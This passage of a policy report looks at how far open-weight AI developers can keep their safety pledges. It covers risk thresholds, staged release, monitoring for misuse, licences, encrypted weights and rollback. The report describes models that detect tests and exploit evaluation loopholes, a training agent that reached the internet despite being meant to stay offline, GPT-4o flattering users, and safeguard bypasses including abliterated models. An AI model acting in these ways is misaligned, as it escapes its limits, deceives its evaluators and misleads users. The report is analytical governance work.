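If the model gives each person a 5% chance of success, the hosted version would lead to an average of 2.5 attacks a year and the open-weight version to 50. The developer could therefore offer the model as a hosted service but shouldn't publish the weights. If the tests might miss half of the model's ability, a safety margin would lower the open-weight limit from 1% to 0.5%.

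Real risks don't multiply this neatly, and nobody can measure most of these quantities accurately. The example also treats resilience as fixed, whereas Concordia AI and Z.ai think open models can increase it by helping defenders find and fix flaws. If society could withstand 20 attacks a year, the open-weight limit would rise to 2%. The two organisations suggest that developers could raise their thresholds over time if resilience increases. That is reasonable if developers first wait for evidence that defences have improved.

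The gap also depends on how well a host controls the use of its model. A host that rarely blocks anyone has little reason to use the higher limit.

### Added risk and total risk

One objection to lower thresholds is that a developer should count only the added risk, meaning the harm its release makes possible beyond what attackers could already do with similar models they can download. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared their models with existing open ones for this reason. Concordia AI and Z.ai agree that a model adds very little risk if it only provides what is already cheap and easy to get, and they recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier.

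The objection is strong for a single release but weaker for a long series. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to two points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous capability. After ten releases, the best open model could score 20 points higher, even though no single release added more than two. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider total risk as well. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold, would eventually stop the increase.

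The comparison can also change during testing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was working on gpt-oss, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. This made gpt-oss seem less of an advance, although its own abilities hadn't changed.

Developers also have to decide which existing models to compare a new one against. Other downloadable models are a fairer comparison than closed ones, because an attacker who uses a closed model has to get past its safeguards and may lose access. The existence of a closed model with the same abilities is therefore a poor reason to publish a new model's weights. Even compared with other downloadable models, a new model could add risk by being easier to run or adapt. Thinking Machines took this into account for Inkling, which can also process images and audio.

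### Staged release

A developer that isn't sure whether to publish the weights can widen access in steps and learn from each one. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

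Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks of evaluation with its partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay gave defenders some time to prepare. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also launched a public ledger listing 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

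It's harder to judge whether the evaluation could have stopped the release. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before its partners had finished, and the model card doesn't include their findings or any criteria for keeping the weights private. Concordia AI and Z.ai present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but Z.ai is describing its own release. Z.ai acknowledged that its control would end once the weights were public.

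In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines proposes that developers should move to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. Its stages can include:

- early hosted access for defenders, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers get the model;
- a hosted fine-tuning service, so vetted defenders can adapt the model while the developer still controls the weights;
- direct access to the model's internals for vetted safety researchers;
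- monitored access for the public, which shows how people try to misuse the model;
- published weights.

The company doesn't want the stages to lead automatically to publication, and says that a model it withholds today may become safe to publish later as defences improve. It hasn't decided what evidence should justify each step or what should stop the process, though it plans to publish more detailed criteria. Without such criteria, a developer could call almost any delay a staged release. Özcan and colleagues also propose a tiered approach to open-weight release.

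Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling for testing, then released the full weights when it launched the model in July 2026, without a long public staging process. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company previewed Inkling-Small at the same time but held back its weights until it had finished testing. The faster approach may be reasonable for models below the frontier, but it means Inkling isn't a test of the full proposal.

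Monitored stages can also miss the most careful attackers, who have a good reason to wait if they know the weights will be public in two weeks. If a developer offers a fine-tuning service as a trial but blocks harmful training data, it won't see what people would do with the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore expect that a developer running such a trial would usually not want to restrict the data. Leaving the data unrestricted gives a more realistic picture of misuse, but the developer then has to watch closely and be ready to delete dangerous versions.

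A developer can also give users part of the model and keep the rest on its own servers, which Casper and colleagues call split deployment. The developer keeps some control, but the model runs slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

### How tests can go wrong

A test can miss abilities that attackers would find. Fine-tuning results depend on the training data and settings, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody knows which combinations a developer has to try. Attackers can also change a model in other ways, such as merging it with another model or removing some of its weights. Most research on tampering has focused on fine-tuning, so a model that passes fine-tuning tests could still fail against a different method.

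Further training can make a model much more capable. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the newer model's gains to later training. In principle, another well-funded group with suitable data and expertise could have made similar gains starting from the public GLM-5.2 weights. OpenAI found much smaller gains in cyber capabilities when it fine-tuned gpt-oss, perhaps because the model had already been trained extensively for this kind of work. Developers therefore can't assume that the results of a short training run show what a larger one would achieve.

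Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Concordia AI and Z.ai say that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves more cautiously during a test, the developer may underestimate the danger. Thinking Machines had Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, check whether Inkling could tell when it was being tested. A developer whose model can do this should treat a reassuring result as weaker evidence and allow a larger safety margin.

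Some dangers appear only after release, when people build better tools for a model. For example, new software might let the model search specialist databases or divide a long attack among several copies. The developer can retest the model with the new tools, but by then the weights are public.

These problems make it easier to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it's safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who made this point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive tests, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer with equally uncertain results for an open-weight model would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable before publishing the weights.

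Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they start testing. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would show what the tests cover, though it wouldn't make them more powerful. If a developer tested its model against a small team with $1 million and six months, an auditor would know that the results don't rule out misuse by a state.

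## Watching for misuse after release

Tests before release can't anticipate everything people will do with a model, so many pledges also require the developer to monitor it afterwards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops held by CAISI and on 87 papers, defines monitoring as any measurement after a system goes into use. It divides monitoring into six categories, from reliability to security against attacks and misuse. In a safety pledge, monitoring normally includes watching for misuse, although under this broader definition a developer that only watched for server faults could claim to monitor its model.

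### What monitoring for misuse requires

A developer that monitors a model for misuse has to do four things:

1. see what people ask the model and what it answers;
2. link those exchanges to an account, so that reviewers can read related requests together;
3. recognise abuse;
4. act on it, for example by blocking the account or warning the authorities.

When someone runs a downloaded copy, the developer has no record of the exchanges, which stay on the user's hardware, and no account to link them to, because the user doesn't need one. The developer's staff may still be good at recognising abuse, but they have nothing to review. They can warn the authorities only if someone else discovers the misuse.

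A third-party host can do all four for its own customers, but privacy may limit what it can pass on to the developer. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

Recognising abuse is difficult even with complete logs. Anthropic analyses how people use Claude with a tool called Clio, which Rao and colleagues say can't definitively determine what a user intends. In biology, the same experiment may help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes an expert who warned that bad actors could "hide in plain sight" behind research that seems legitimate.

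### How Anthropic found a case of possible misuse

The disclosure about Claude and biological weapons that CBS News reported comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes five case studies on biology. The first gives the most detail on how the company found the activity.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of this research and a military setting, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application.

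The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform disguised where the traffic came from and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content. But its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service. Anthropic banned all accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays that carried the traffic, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities.

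If the researchers had used a downloaded open-weight model instead, its developer would have known almost nothing about this.

| What Anthropic did | What an open releaser could have done |
|---|---|
| Its classifier flagged the request | Supplied a filter with the weights, which would have alerted only the people running the model, if they left it on |
| Reviewers read the request and noticed the military institute | Nothing, unless the researchers made the application public |
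| Investigators linked the request to a platform and other accounts | Nothing, since the researchers would have needed neither |
| It banned the accounts and helped take down the relays | Nothing, since there would have been no accounts or relays |
| It warned other companies and governments | The same, but only if someone had told it about the case |
| It noticed when the platform's operator returned | Nothing |

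The open releaser would have counted at most one more download. The researchers would have had no need to disguise their location, so the releaser would not have had that warning sign either.

Anthropic's monitoring had serious gaps too. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the company disrupted every operation it described. In this case, though, the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

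In two of the other biology cases, which involved toxins and venoms, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds. The company concludes that it also needs information about users and their institutions, and some retained data. A developer that publishes a model's weights could include an excellent classifier and still have none of this information. Retained data also let Anthropic search 30 days of past activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

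All of this is Anthropic's own account, and the company withholds the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm. The case is therefore better evidence of what a host can see than of how close anyone came to building a weapon.

### Indirect signals

Open releasers have some other sources of information. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.ai (itself an open releaser) recommend several, but acknowledge that these "do not close the visibility gap".

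A developer that also hosts its model can use its service as a sample of how people misuse the model. If Mistral sees a new kind of abuse on its servers, it can assume that some people are trying the same with downloaded copies of Large 4. But the sample is biased, because people who expect monitoring have a reason to go elsewhere. After Anthropic's first round of bans, the platform's developer changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models. It also had a test that failed if Claude received a prompt it would normally refuse. The prompts Anthropic most wanted to see were therefore the most likely to be missing from its logs. Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models were open-weight.

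Public derivatives show how people have modified a model. CBS News reported that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models edited to stop them refusing requests. A developer can check how quickly such a version of its own model appears, then download and test it. But the listing doesn't show who uses the version or why, and an attacker who modifies a model privately doesn't need to upload it. Many developers may not check even the public versions. A participant in CAISI's workshops said that many organisations weren't monitoring whether people had fine-tuned their models to produce child sexual abuse material.

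Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one person may download it several times and one copy may serve thousands. The counts can help a developer decide which model's flaws are most urgent, but they don't show whether a model is being used by a hospital or a criminal gang.

Outsiders sometimes discover misuse that the developer can't see. Casper and colleagues cite investigations, including one by the Internet Watch Foundation, that found modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Investigators can find this misuse because people share the images. But someone who uses a model to plan an attack may leave no public trace until they carry it out.

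Other outside reports concern flaws rather than actual misuse. Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, told Moonshot that it had bypassed Kimi 2.6's safeguards and obtained instructions for making weapons. Mindgard told CBS News that it had received no reply. Moonshot may have acted on the report privately, but outsiders can't tell. A developer that publishes its model's weights could promise to acknowledge such reports within a set time, and an auditor could check whether it did.

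A company that hosts its model may also discover misuse of another developer's model. One person whose accounts Anthropic banned was building software to plan attacks on air defences, and had connected it to a separate model running on an internal network. Anthropic doesn't name that model or say where it came from. If it was an open-weight model, Anthropic could have warned its developer about a use the developer had no other way to see, though the developer still couldn't have stopped it. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend shared early-warning systems for this purpose, but Rao and colleagues describe information sharing between AI organisations as immature.

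With these sources, an open releaser can keep a weaker version of a promise to monitor for misuse. It can learn about some kinds of misuse, but not how common they are or who is responsible. It also risks searching where information is easiest to find, which participants in CAISI's workshops called the streetlight effect. Those places are its own service and public uploads, and careful attackers can avoid both.

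### Tracing a model to its source

If the police find an AI model on a suspect's computer, its developer may be able to help them work out which published model it came from. Casper and colleagues describe two main ways to do this.

Before release, a developer can build a model watermark, sometimes called a fingerprint, into the weights. It might be an unusual response to a secret prompt, or a faint pattern spread across the weights. It identifies the model itself, unlike a mark in the images or audio that a model generates.

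The second is heritage inference, which doesn't require the developer to prepare anything. Researchers compare the weights of two models and use statistical tests to judge whether their developers trained them independently or whether one descends from the other. With enough comparisons, they can reconstruct a family tree of models.

Watermarking and heritage inference both have limits. An attacker may be able to remove a watermark by combining several kinds of tampering, or by training a new model on the old one's outputs (distillation). Work on heritage inference has mostly focused on models with a single parent, so the method struggles with models made by merging several others. Mapping all the models on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and people may add thousands of models a day. A false match could also get a developer blamed for a model it had nothing to do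 with.

Even a perfect method would identify only the model, not who had used it or what they had asked, and investigators would need a copy of the model to examine. Concordia AI and Z.ai reasonably present these methods as ways to make anonymous misuse harder and to help trace it afterwards, but the methods can't replace monitoring.

Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight models released in 2025, including gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5. They caution that developers may use unreported safeguards. A developer could easily keep a promise to add a watermark and publish a way to check for it, as long as it didn't also promise that the watermark would survive tampering.

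### Reporting incidents

Monitoring means looking for misuse, while incident reporting means telling others about misuse the developer already knows of. A developer that publishes a model's weights can promise to pass on what it learns, but it can't promise to learn of every incident. Small differences in wording therefore matter, as these invented clauses show.

| Clause | Verdict for downloaded copies | Reason |
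|---|---|---|
| "We will detect misuse of our models" | Can be kept in a weaker form | The developer can look for public signs but can't see private use |
| "We will search public model hubs for harmful versions of our models every month" | Can be kept | The developer can do this without controlling any copies |
| "We will report all serious incidents involving our models" | Can be kept in a weaker form | The developer can report only the incidents it hears about |
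| "We will report serious incidents within three days of learning of them" | Can be kept | It requires only information the developer already has |

According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to "track and report serious incidents". These developers can report incidents as well as anyone, but their tracking will be weaker. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments require frontier developers to disclose incidents "on an ongoing basis". A developer that publishes its weights could comply, but it would probably have far less to disclose than Anthropic does.

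A reporting clause also needs to define an incident and specify who should receive reports. Rao and colleagues cite research that found no central body for receiving reports and no clear definition of "AI incident", and note that existing databases each use their own criteria. Workshop participants complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that efforts to track them depend on news coverage. If an open releaser also learns about incidents mainly from the news, its reports will add little to what the public already knows.

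Developers who must report only the incidents they know about may have a reason not to look for more. Anthropic had five biology cases to disclose because it investigated its users, while a developer that never searched could honestly submit an empty report. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer searched as well as what it found.

### Misleading claims of compliance

Accurate monitoring figures can still give a false impression of compliance. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and also hosts the model itself. It reports that it monitors all traffic, that it banned 1,000 accounts last year, and that misuse fell from 4 to 1 in every 10,000 conversations. These figures cover only the hosted service, because the company has no traffic or account data for downloaded copies. If it cites them as evidence that it monitors all use of the model, the claim is false.

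The published misuse rate may have fallen only because the company tightened its filters and the people it blocked switched to downloaded copies, which would leave total misuse the same.

An auditor can check a company's claim about misuse by asking which copies of the model the figures cover, whether they include hosted customers with zero data retention, and how the company learned of each incident. A company can't know that nobody has misused its open-weight model, so it should claim only that it has found no misuse and describe where it looked.

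## Limits on who may use a model and for what

Developers limit how people use their models. They forbid certain uses through licences and acceptable-use policies. They choose users by checking identities or approving downloads. They block or restrict use with filters, account bans and rate limits (caps on how many requests an account can make). A company that hosts its model can do all of this for as long as it runs the service, but a developer that publishes the weights can no longer do most of it after the first download.

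| Type of limit | What an open releaser can still do after the first download |
|---|---|
| Telling users | Keep its terms in force, though it can't make anyone follow them |
| Choosing users | Refuse new requests on its own download page, though people who have a copy can pass it on |
| Stopping uses | Block requests and accounts on its own hosted service, if it has one |

### Permissive and restricted licences

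A developer can publish weights under a permissive licence, which allows any use, or a use-restricting licence, which lets people run, modify and share the weights only if they avoid certain purposes. The best-known use-restricting licences are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), their restrictions generally pass to derivatives, so someone who fine-tunes a RAIL model and shares the result should impose the same limits.

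Most developers choose permissive terms. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Open-source licences accounted for 61.5%, and licences with use restrictions for 12.1%. Restrictions seem more common on prominent models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found use policies on about 21% of the top 500.

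Meta released Llama 3.2 under its own licence in 2024 and Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

| | Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0) | Llama 3.2 (Llama 3.2 Community License) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden purposes | None | Anything that breaks the law or Meta's Acceptable Use Policy |
| Duties when sharing copies | Include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files | Include Meta's attribution notice |
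| Names of derivatives | No required name | Must begin with "Llama" |
| Ending the permission | Irrevocable for users who follow the conditions | Meta can end it if the user breaks the terms |

Meta's Llama licence requires users to "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy", a separate document that lists the forbidden uses. The policy for Llama 2, an earlier version, ruled out violence, terrorism, harassment and practising law or medicine without a licence.

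Some developers write their own licences without limiting what the model may be used for. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, lets people use the model "without restriction". The only condition Moonshot added, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, is that very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2". An auditor therefore has to read a custom licence to find out whether it forbids any harmful use.

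### What enforcement requires

Suppose someone uses a downloaded copy of Llama 3.2 to write threatening messages, which breaks Meta's terms. To enforce the licence, Meta would need:

- to find out about the messages and learn that Llama produced them;
- to identify the person responsible;
- a court with authority over that person, whose orders someone will carry out where they live or keep their money;
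- a valid legal claim.

Detection is difficult because the messages don't show which model wrote them. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking whether people follow these licences as "severely lacking". Existing software can scan a project for licensed components, but it is less good at showing how people use them.

The legal claim may fail even if Meta has the evidence. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that model weights probably aren't eligible for copyright under US law, because an automated process creates them and they are purely functional. A copyright licence permits what would otherwise be infringement. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, using them without permission isn't infringement, and Meta can't enforce the licence's conditions through copyright.

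The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who gets Llama from a stranger's upload may never have accepted Meta's terms. Henderson and Lemley add that some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. No court had settled these questions when they wrote, and they knew of no developer that had sued over its responsible-use terms, even where misuse was obvious.

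Publishing the weights doesn't fully explain why developers fail to enforce their licences. Henderson and Lemley point out that the largest AI companies can afford lawyers, and that image generators offered perfect test cases because their licences effectively ban sexual images of people who haven't consented. A company that knows who is breaking its licence and does nothing is choosing not to act, not unable to. But lawsuits come after the harm, and can only be brought against people the company can identify.

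A company that hosts its own model can usually enforce limits on its use without going to court. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer's account after finding that the developer had used its model to build a bot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate.

Governments can act against misuse of open models without relying on the licence. San Francisco's City Attorney used California's law on unfair business practices to sue the operators of websites that made non-consensual sexual images with modified open image models. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach because they think legislators, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid.

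Use restrictions still have some value, because a company with a reputation to protect will probably follow them and a model hub can cite them when it removes a harmful derivative. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) went further, arguing that licensing could be "a powerful tool" for preventing harm immediately, though it acknowledged "limitations in enforcing such terms".

### Restrictions that disappear from derivatives

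A restriction can influence law-abiding users only if they know about it. People who modify a model usually publish the result on a new page with its own licence information, and nothing makes them copy the original terms. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often the restrictions remain visible.

Researchers collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used the metadata, descriptions and names to identify 1,033,781 links between a model and its derivative. They then wrote a program to search licence texts for limits on behaviour, such as bans on surveillance or malware. The program correctly classified 189 of 200 licences that the researchers had also classified with the help of a human annotator and GPT-5.

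Xu and colleagues started with 1,916 original models that carried use restrictions and followed their descendants for up to ten steps, each a single modification such as fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model. On the fitted curve, the share of descendants with visible restrictions halved every 1.31 steps, so about 80% of the restrictions were gone after three.

Researchers also checked whether an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied to a model. An outsider could do so for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% of models seven steps away, though the share rose above half for some of the steps in between.

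Much of the loss comes from people leaving out licence information, but some people replace restrictive terms with permissive ones. Of the models made by merging only restricted models, 4.5% had a permissive licence, compared with 6.6% of those made by merging restricted and unrestricted models. The gap is small, and differences in the models' ages may explain part of it.

These figures cover only the terms shown on model pages. A restriction may still legally bind someone whose page doesn't mention it. The study covers one platform at one time and leaves out repositories with restricted access, so it can't show whether approving each download slows the loss of restrictions. Restrictions can also disappear when developers build models into software. Another study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, reports that 35.5% of moves from a model to an application dropped restrictive clauses.

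Hugging Face could reduce the problem by requiring a licence on every model. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, the share of models with clear terms fell below one in five by the seventh step without this rule. Applying the rule to half the models that lacked usable licence information delayed that drop to between eight and nine steps on average, and applying it to three quarters delayed it to about 20. Copying the parent's licence to half of these models instead made almost no difference, because many families of models have no ancestor with clear terms. Better labels would help honest users and auditors, but they wouldn't stop anyone who chose to ignore them.

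### Gated downloads and identity checks

With a gated download, people must request the weights, usually by giving their name and accepting the terms, and the developer can approve or refuse each request. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* suggests that developers consider making users agree to a licence before they get access. This strengthens a contract claim, because the developer can show that a particular person accepted the terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) warns rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises them to add contracts or gated access.

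Restricting who may download a model's weights is only as effective as the developer's check on applicants. If people can type any name into a form and receive the weights automatically, the developer has a list of names but doesn't know who has the weights. A developer that verifies identity documents and calls the applicant's employer learns much more, but it will approve fewer people and spend more on each.

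Even strict access requirements control only who can download the weights from the developer's own page. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access, and someone leaked the weights within about two weeks. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites that hosted Llama, but gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests.

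The licence also affects how useful a gate is. If a developer gates a model under an Apache 2.0 licence, an approved user can legally post the weights on an open site the same day. A gate is more useful when the developer also forbids sharing, keeps the group small and can take action against a member who leaks the weights. This is restricted access for a known group, which is a stage before open release.

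Third-party hosts can check identities after the weights are public, but only for their own customers. Nvidia, for example, offers a hosted trial of Muse Glimmer under its own terms of service, although the model itself has an Apache 2.0 licence (NVIDIA, *Muse Glimmer*). Nvidia could therefore ban a customer for something that Meta's licence permits, but the customer could then download the weights and continue using the model.

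### Split, hardware-locked and encrypted weights

Several technical schemes could let people run a model on their own machines while the developer keeps some control.

| Scheme | How it works | Control it could restore | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split weights | The user's computer runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest | Ban accounts, limit use and switch the model off | Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part |
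| Hardware-locked weights | The weights work only on approved processors | Choose which machines can run the model | An approved machine can still run harmful requests |
| Encrypted weights | The file is unreadable until the developer supplies a key to a protected part of the processor | Refuse a key, or stop renewing it | One leaked, decrypted copy defeats the scheme |

Splitting a model's weights between the user's computer and the developer's server would slow the model down. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token normally requires the whole model, so the user's computer would have to contact the server for every token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would involve 50 seconds of network delay. The developer would also have to run servers for as long as anyone used the model. Filtering requests would be harder than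 on an ordinary hosted service because the servers would receive intermediate numbers instead of the user's text.

Hardware locks and encryption avoid most of that delay, because the whole model runs on one machine. Cloud companies already sell some of the technology as "confidential computing", in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and proves which software it is running. But a cloud company guards its own machines, whereas an attacker who owns the computer can open it and tamper with the parts. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors this way. Users would also need suitable chips, and the developer would have to run a reliable service for issuing keys. Concordia AI and Z.ai point out that encrypted weights remain unproven on frontier-scale models.

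A developer could promise to withdraw a model within a week, even from users who rarely go online, if the model's keys expired weekly. A permanent hardware lock would let the developer decide who got the model but not withdraw it later. Neither scheme would let the developer see prompts or block a particular request unless the protected software also contained a filter.

A model released in any of these ways isn't open-weight in the ordinary sense. People may be able to download a file, but they can't run the complete model without the developer's permission, and they usually can't inspect or retrain it. They would also lose access if the company closed its servers or went bankrupt. While the scheme remained secure, the developer could keep some pledges that it couldn't keep after an ordinary open-weight release, such as a promise to limit who can run the model. An auditor should ask what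 the developer would do if someone published a decrypted copy, because that copy would be an ordinary open-weight model.

### "We prohibit" and "we prevent"

Whether a developer can keep a pledge to limit the use of downloaded copies depends on the pledge's wording. The developer can truthfully say that it prohibits a use if its licence forbids that use, but not that it prevents the use, because a licence doesn't stop a downloaded copy from running.

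| Clause | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We prohibit the use of our models to develop weapons" | Can be kept | The developer only has to put the ban in its licence |
| "We require everyone who downloads from our page to accept our use policy" | Can be kept | It covers only the developer's own page |
| "We enforce our use policy" | Can be kept in a weaker form | The developer can act only against violators it can find and reach |
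| "We make our models available only to verified users" | Cannot be kept | Anyone with a copy can share it |
| "We prevent the use of our models to develop weapons" | Cannot be kept | The developer can't block requests to other people's copies |

Developers of some open models can't truthfully say even that they prohibit certain uses. Meta couldn't base such a claim about Muse Glimmer on its licence, Apache 2.0, which doesn't forbid any purpose. A separate use policy doesn't easily solve this, because *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* describes permissive licences as "fundamentally incompatible" with such restrictions. A user could reasonably reply that the licence had already given them permission.

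A true prohibition is also weak evidence of a model's safety. A developer estimating the residual risk of publishing a model's weights shouldn't assume that a ban on weapons development will stop someone who is willing to build a weapon.

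## Rollback, withdrawal and pledges to halt deployment

A developer that can't control who uses its model may still promise to halt it if something goes wrong. "Halt" can mean five different actions, and publishing the weights affects each one differently.

| Act | When an open releaser loses the power to do it | What it can still do after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Never for its own runs, but anyone with the weights can train the model further | Stop its own runs |
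| Cancel a release | When it publishes the weights | Cancel later models |
| Stop distributing | Never for its own page, but this has less effect once others re-upload the weights | Take down its download page |
| Replace a version | At the first download | Publish a corrected version and install it on its own service |
| End all use | At the first download | Close its own service |

A pledge to "halt deployment of any model that exceeds our risk threshold" can be read in two ways when the model has already been published. A company that discovers such a model could take down the download page, cancel the model's successor and report that it has kept its promise. A government that understood "halt" to mean ending all use would disagree. An auditor should therefore write down which of the five acts a clause requires before giving a verdict.

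### Stopping a training run

A developer can stop its own training no matter how it releases its models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026, an agent OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and the use of outside tools for its most capable models.

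A developer that publishes model weights could take all these steps on its own computers. But if it had already published an earlier version of the model, other people could keep training that version and connecting it to tools.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began sending an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host adds to every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

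The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

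A developer that had published the weights could have restored the old version on its own service. For downloaded copies, it could only have recommended a different system prompt and advised users to reinstall the earlier weights. The trial suggests that some users wouldn't have wanted to switch back, because they liked the faulty version.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later because of the US export controls described earlier. The government's directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

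Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, about 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

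Anthropic argued that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. This is the company's own account, and it says the directive didn't explain the government's concern in detail. If Anthropic is right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers because they could have used another model.

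The case is still good evidence that a host can control its model. Anthropic cut off all customers' access to Fable 5, corrected a safeguard and restored access with the correction applied to everyone. It also restored access to Mythos 5 in steps, starting with a set of US organisations. An open releaser under the same order could have closed its own service and download page, but people who already had copies could have kept using them throughout the 18 days. After the page reopened, anyone running the weights could have left out the new classifier.

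### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

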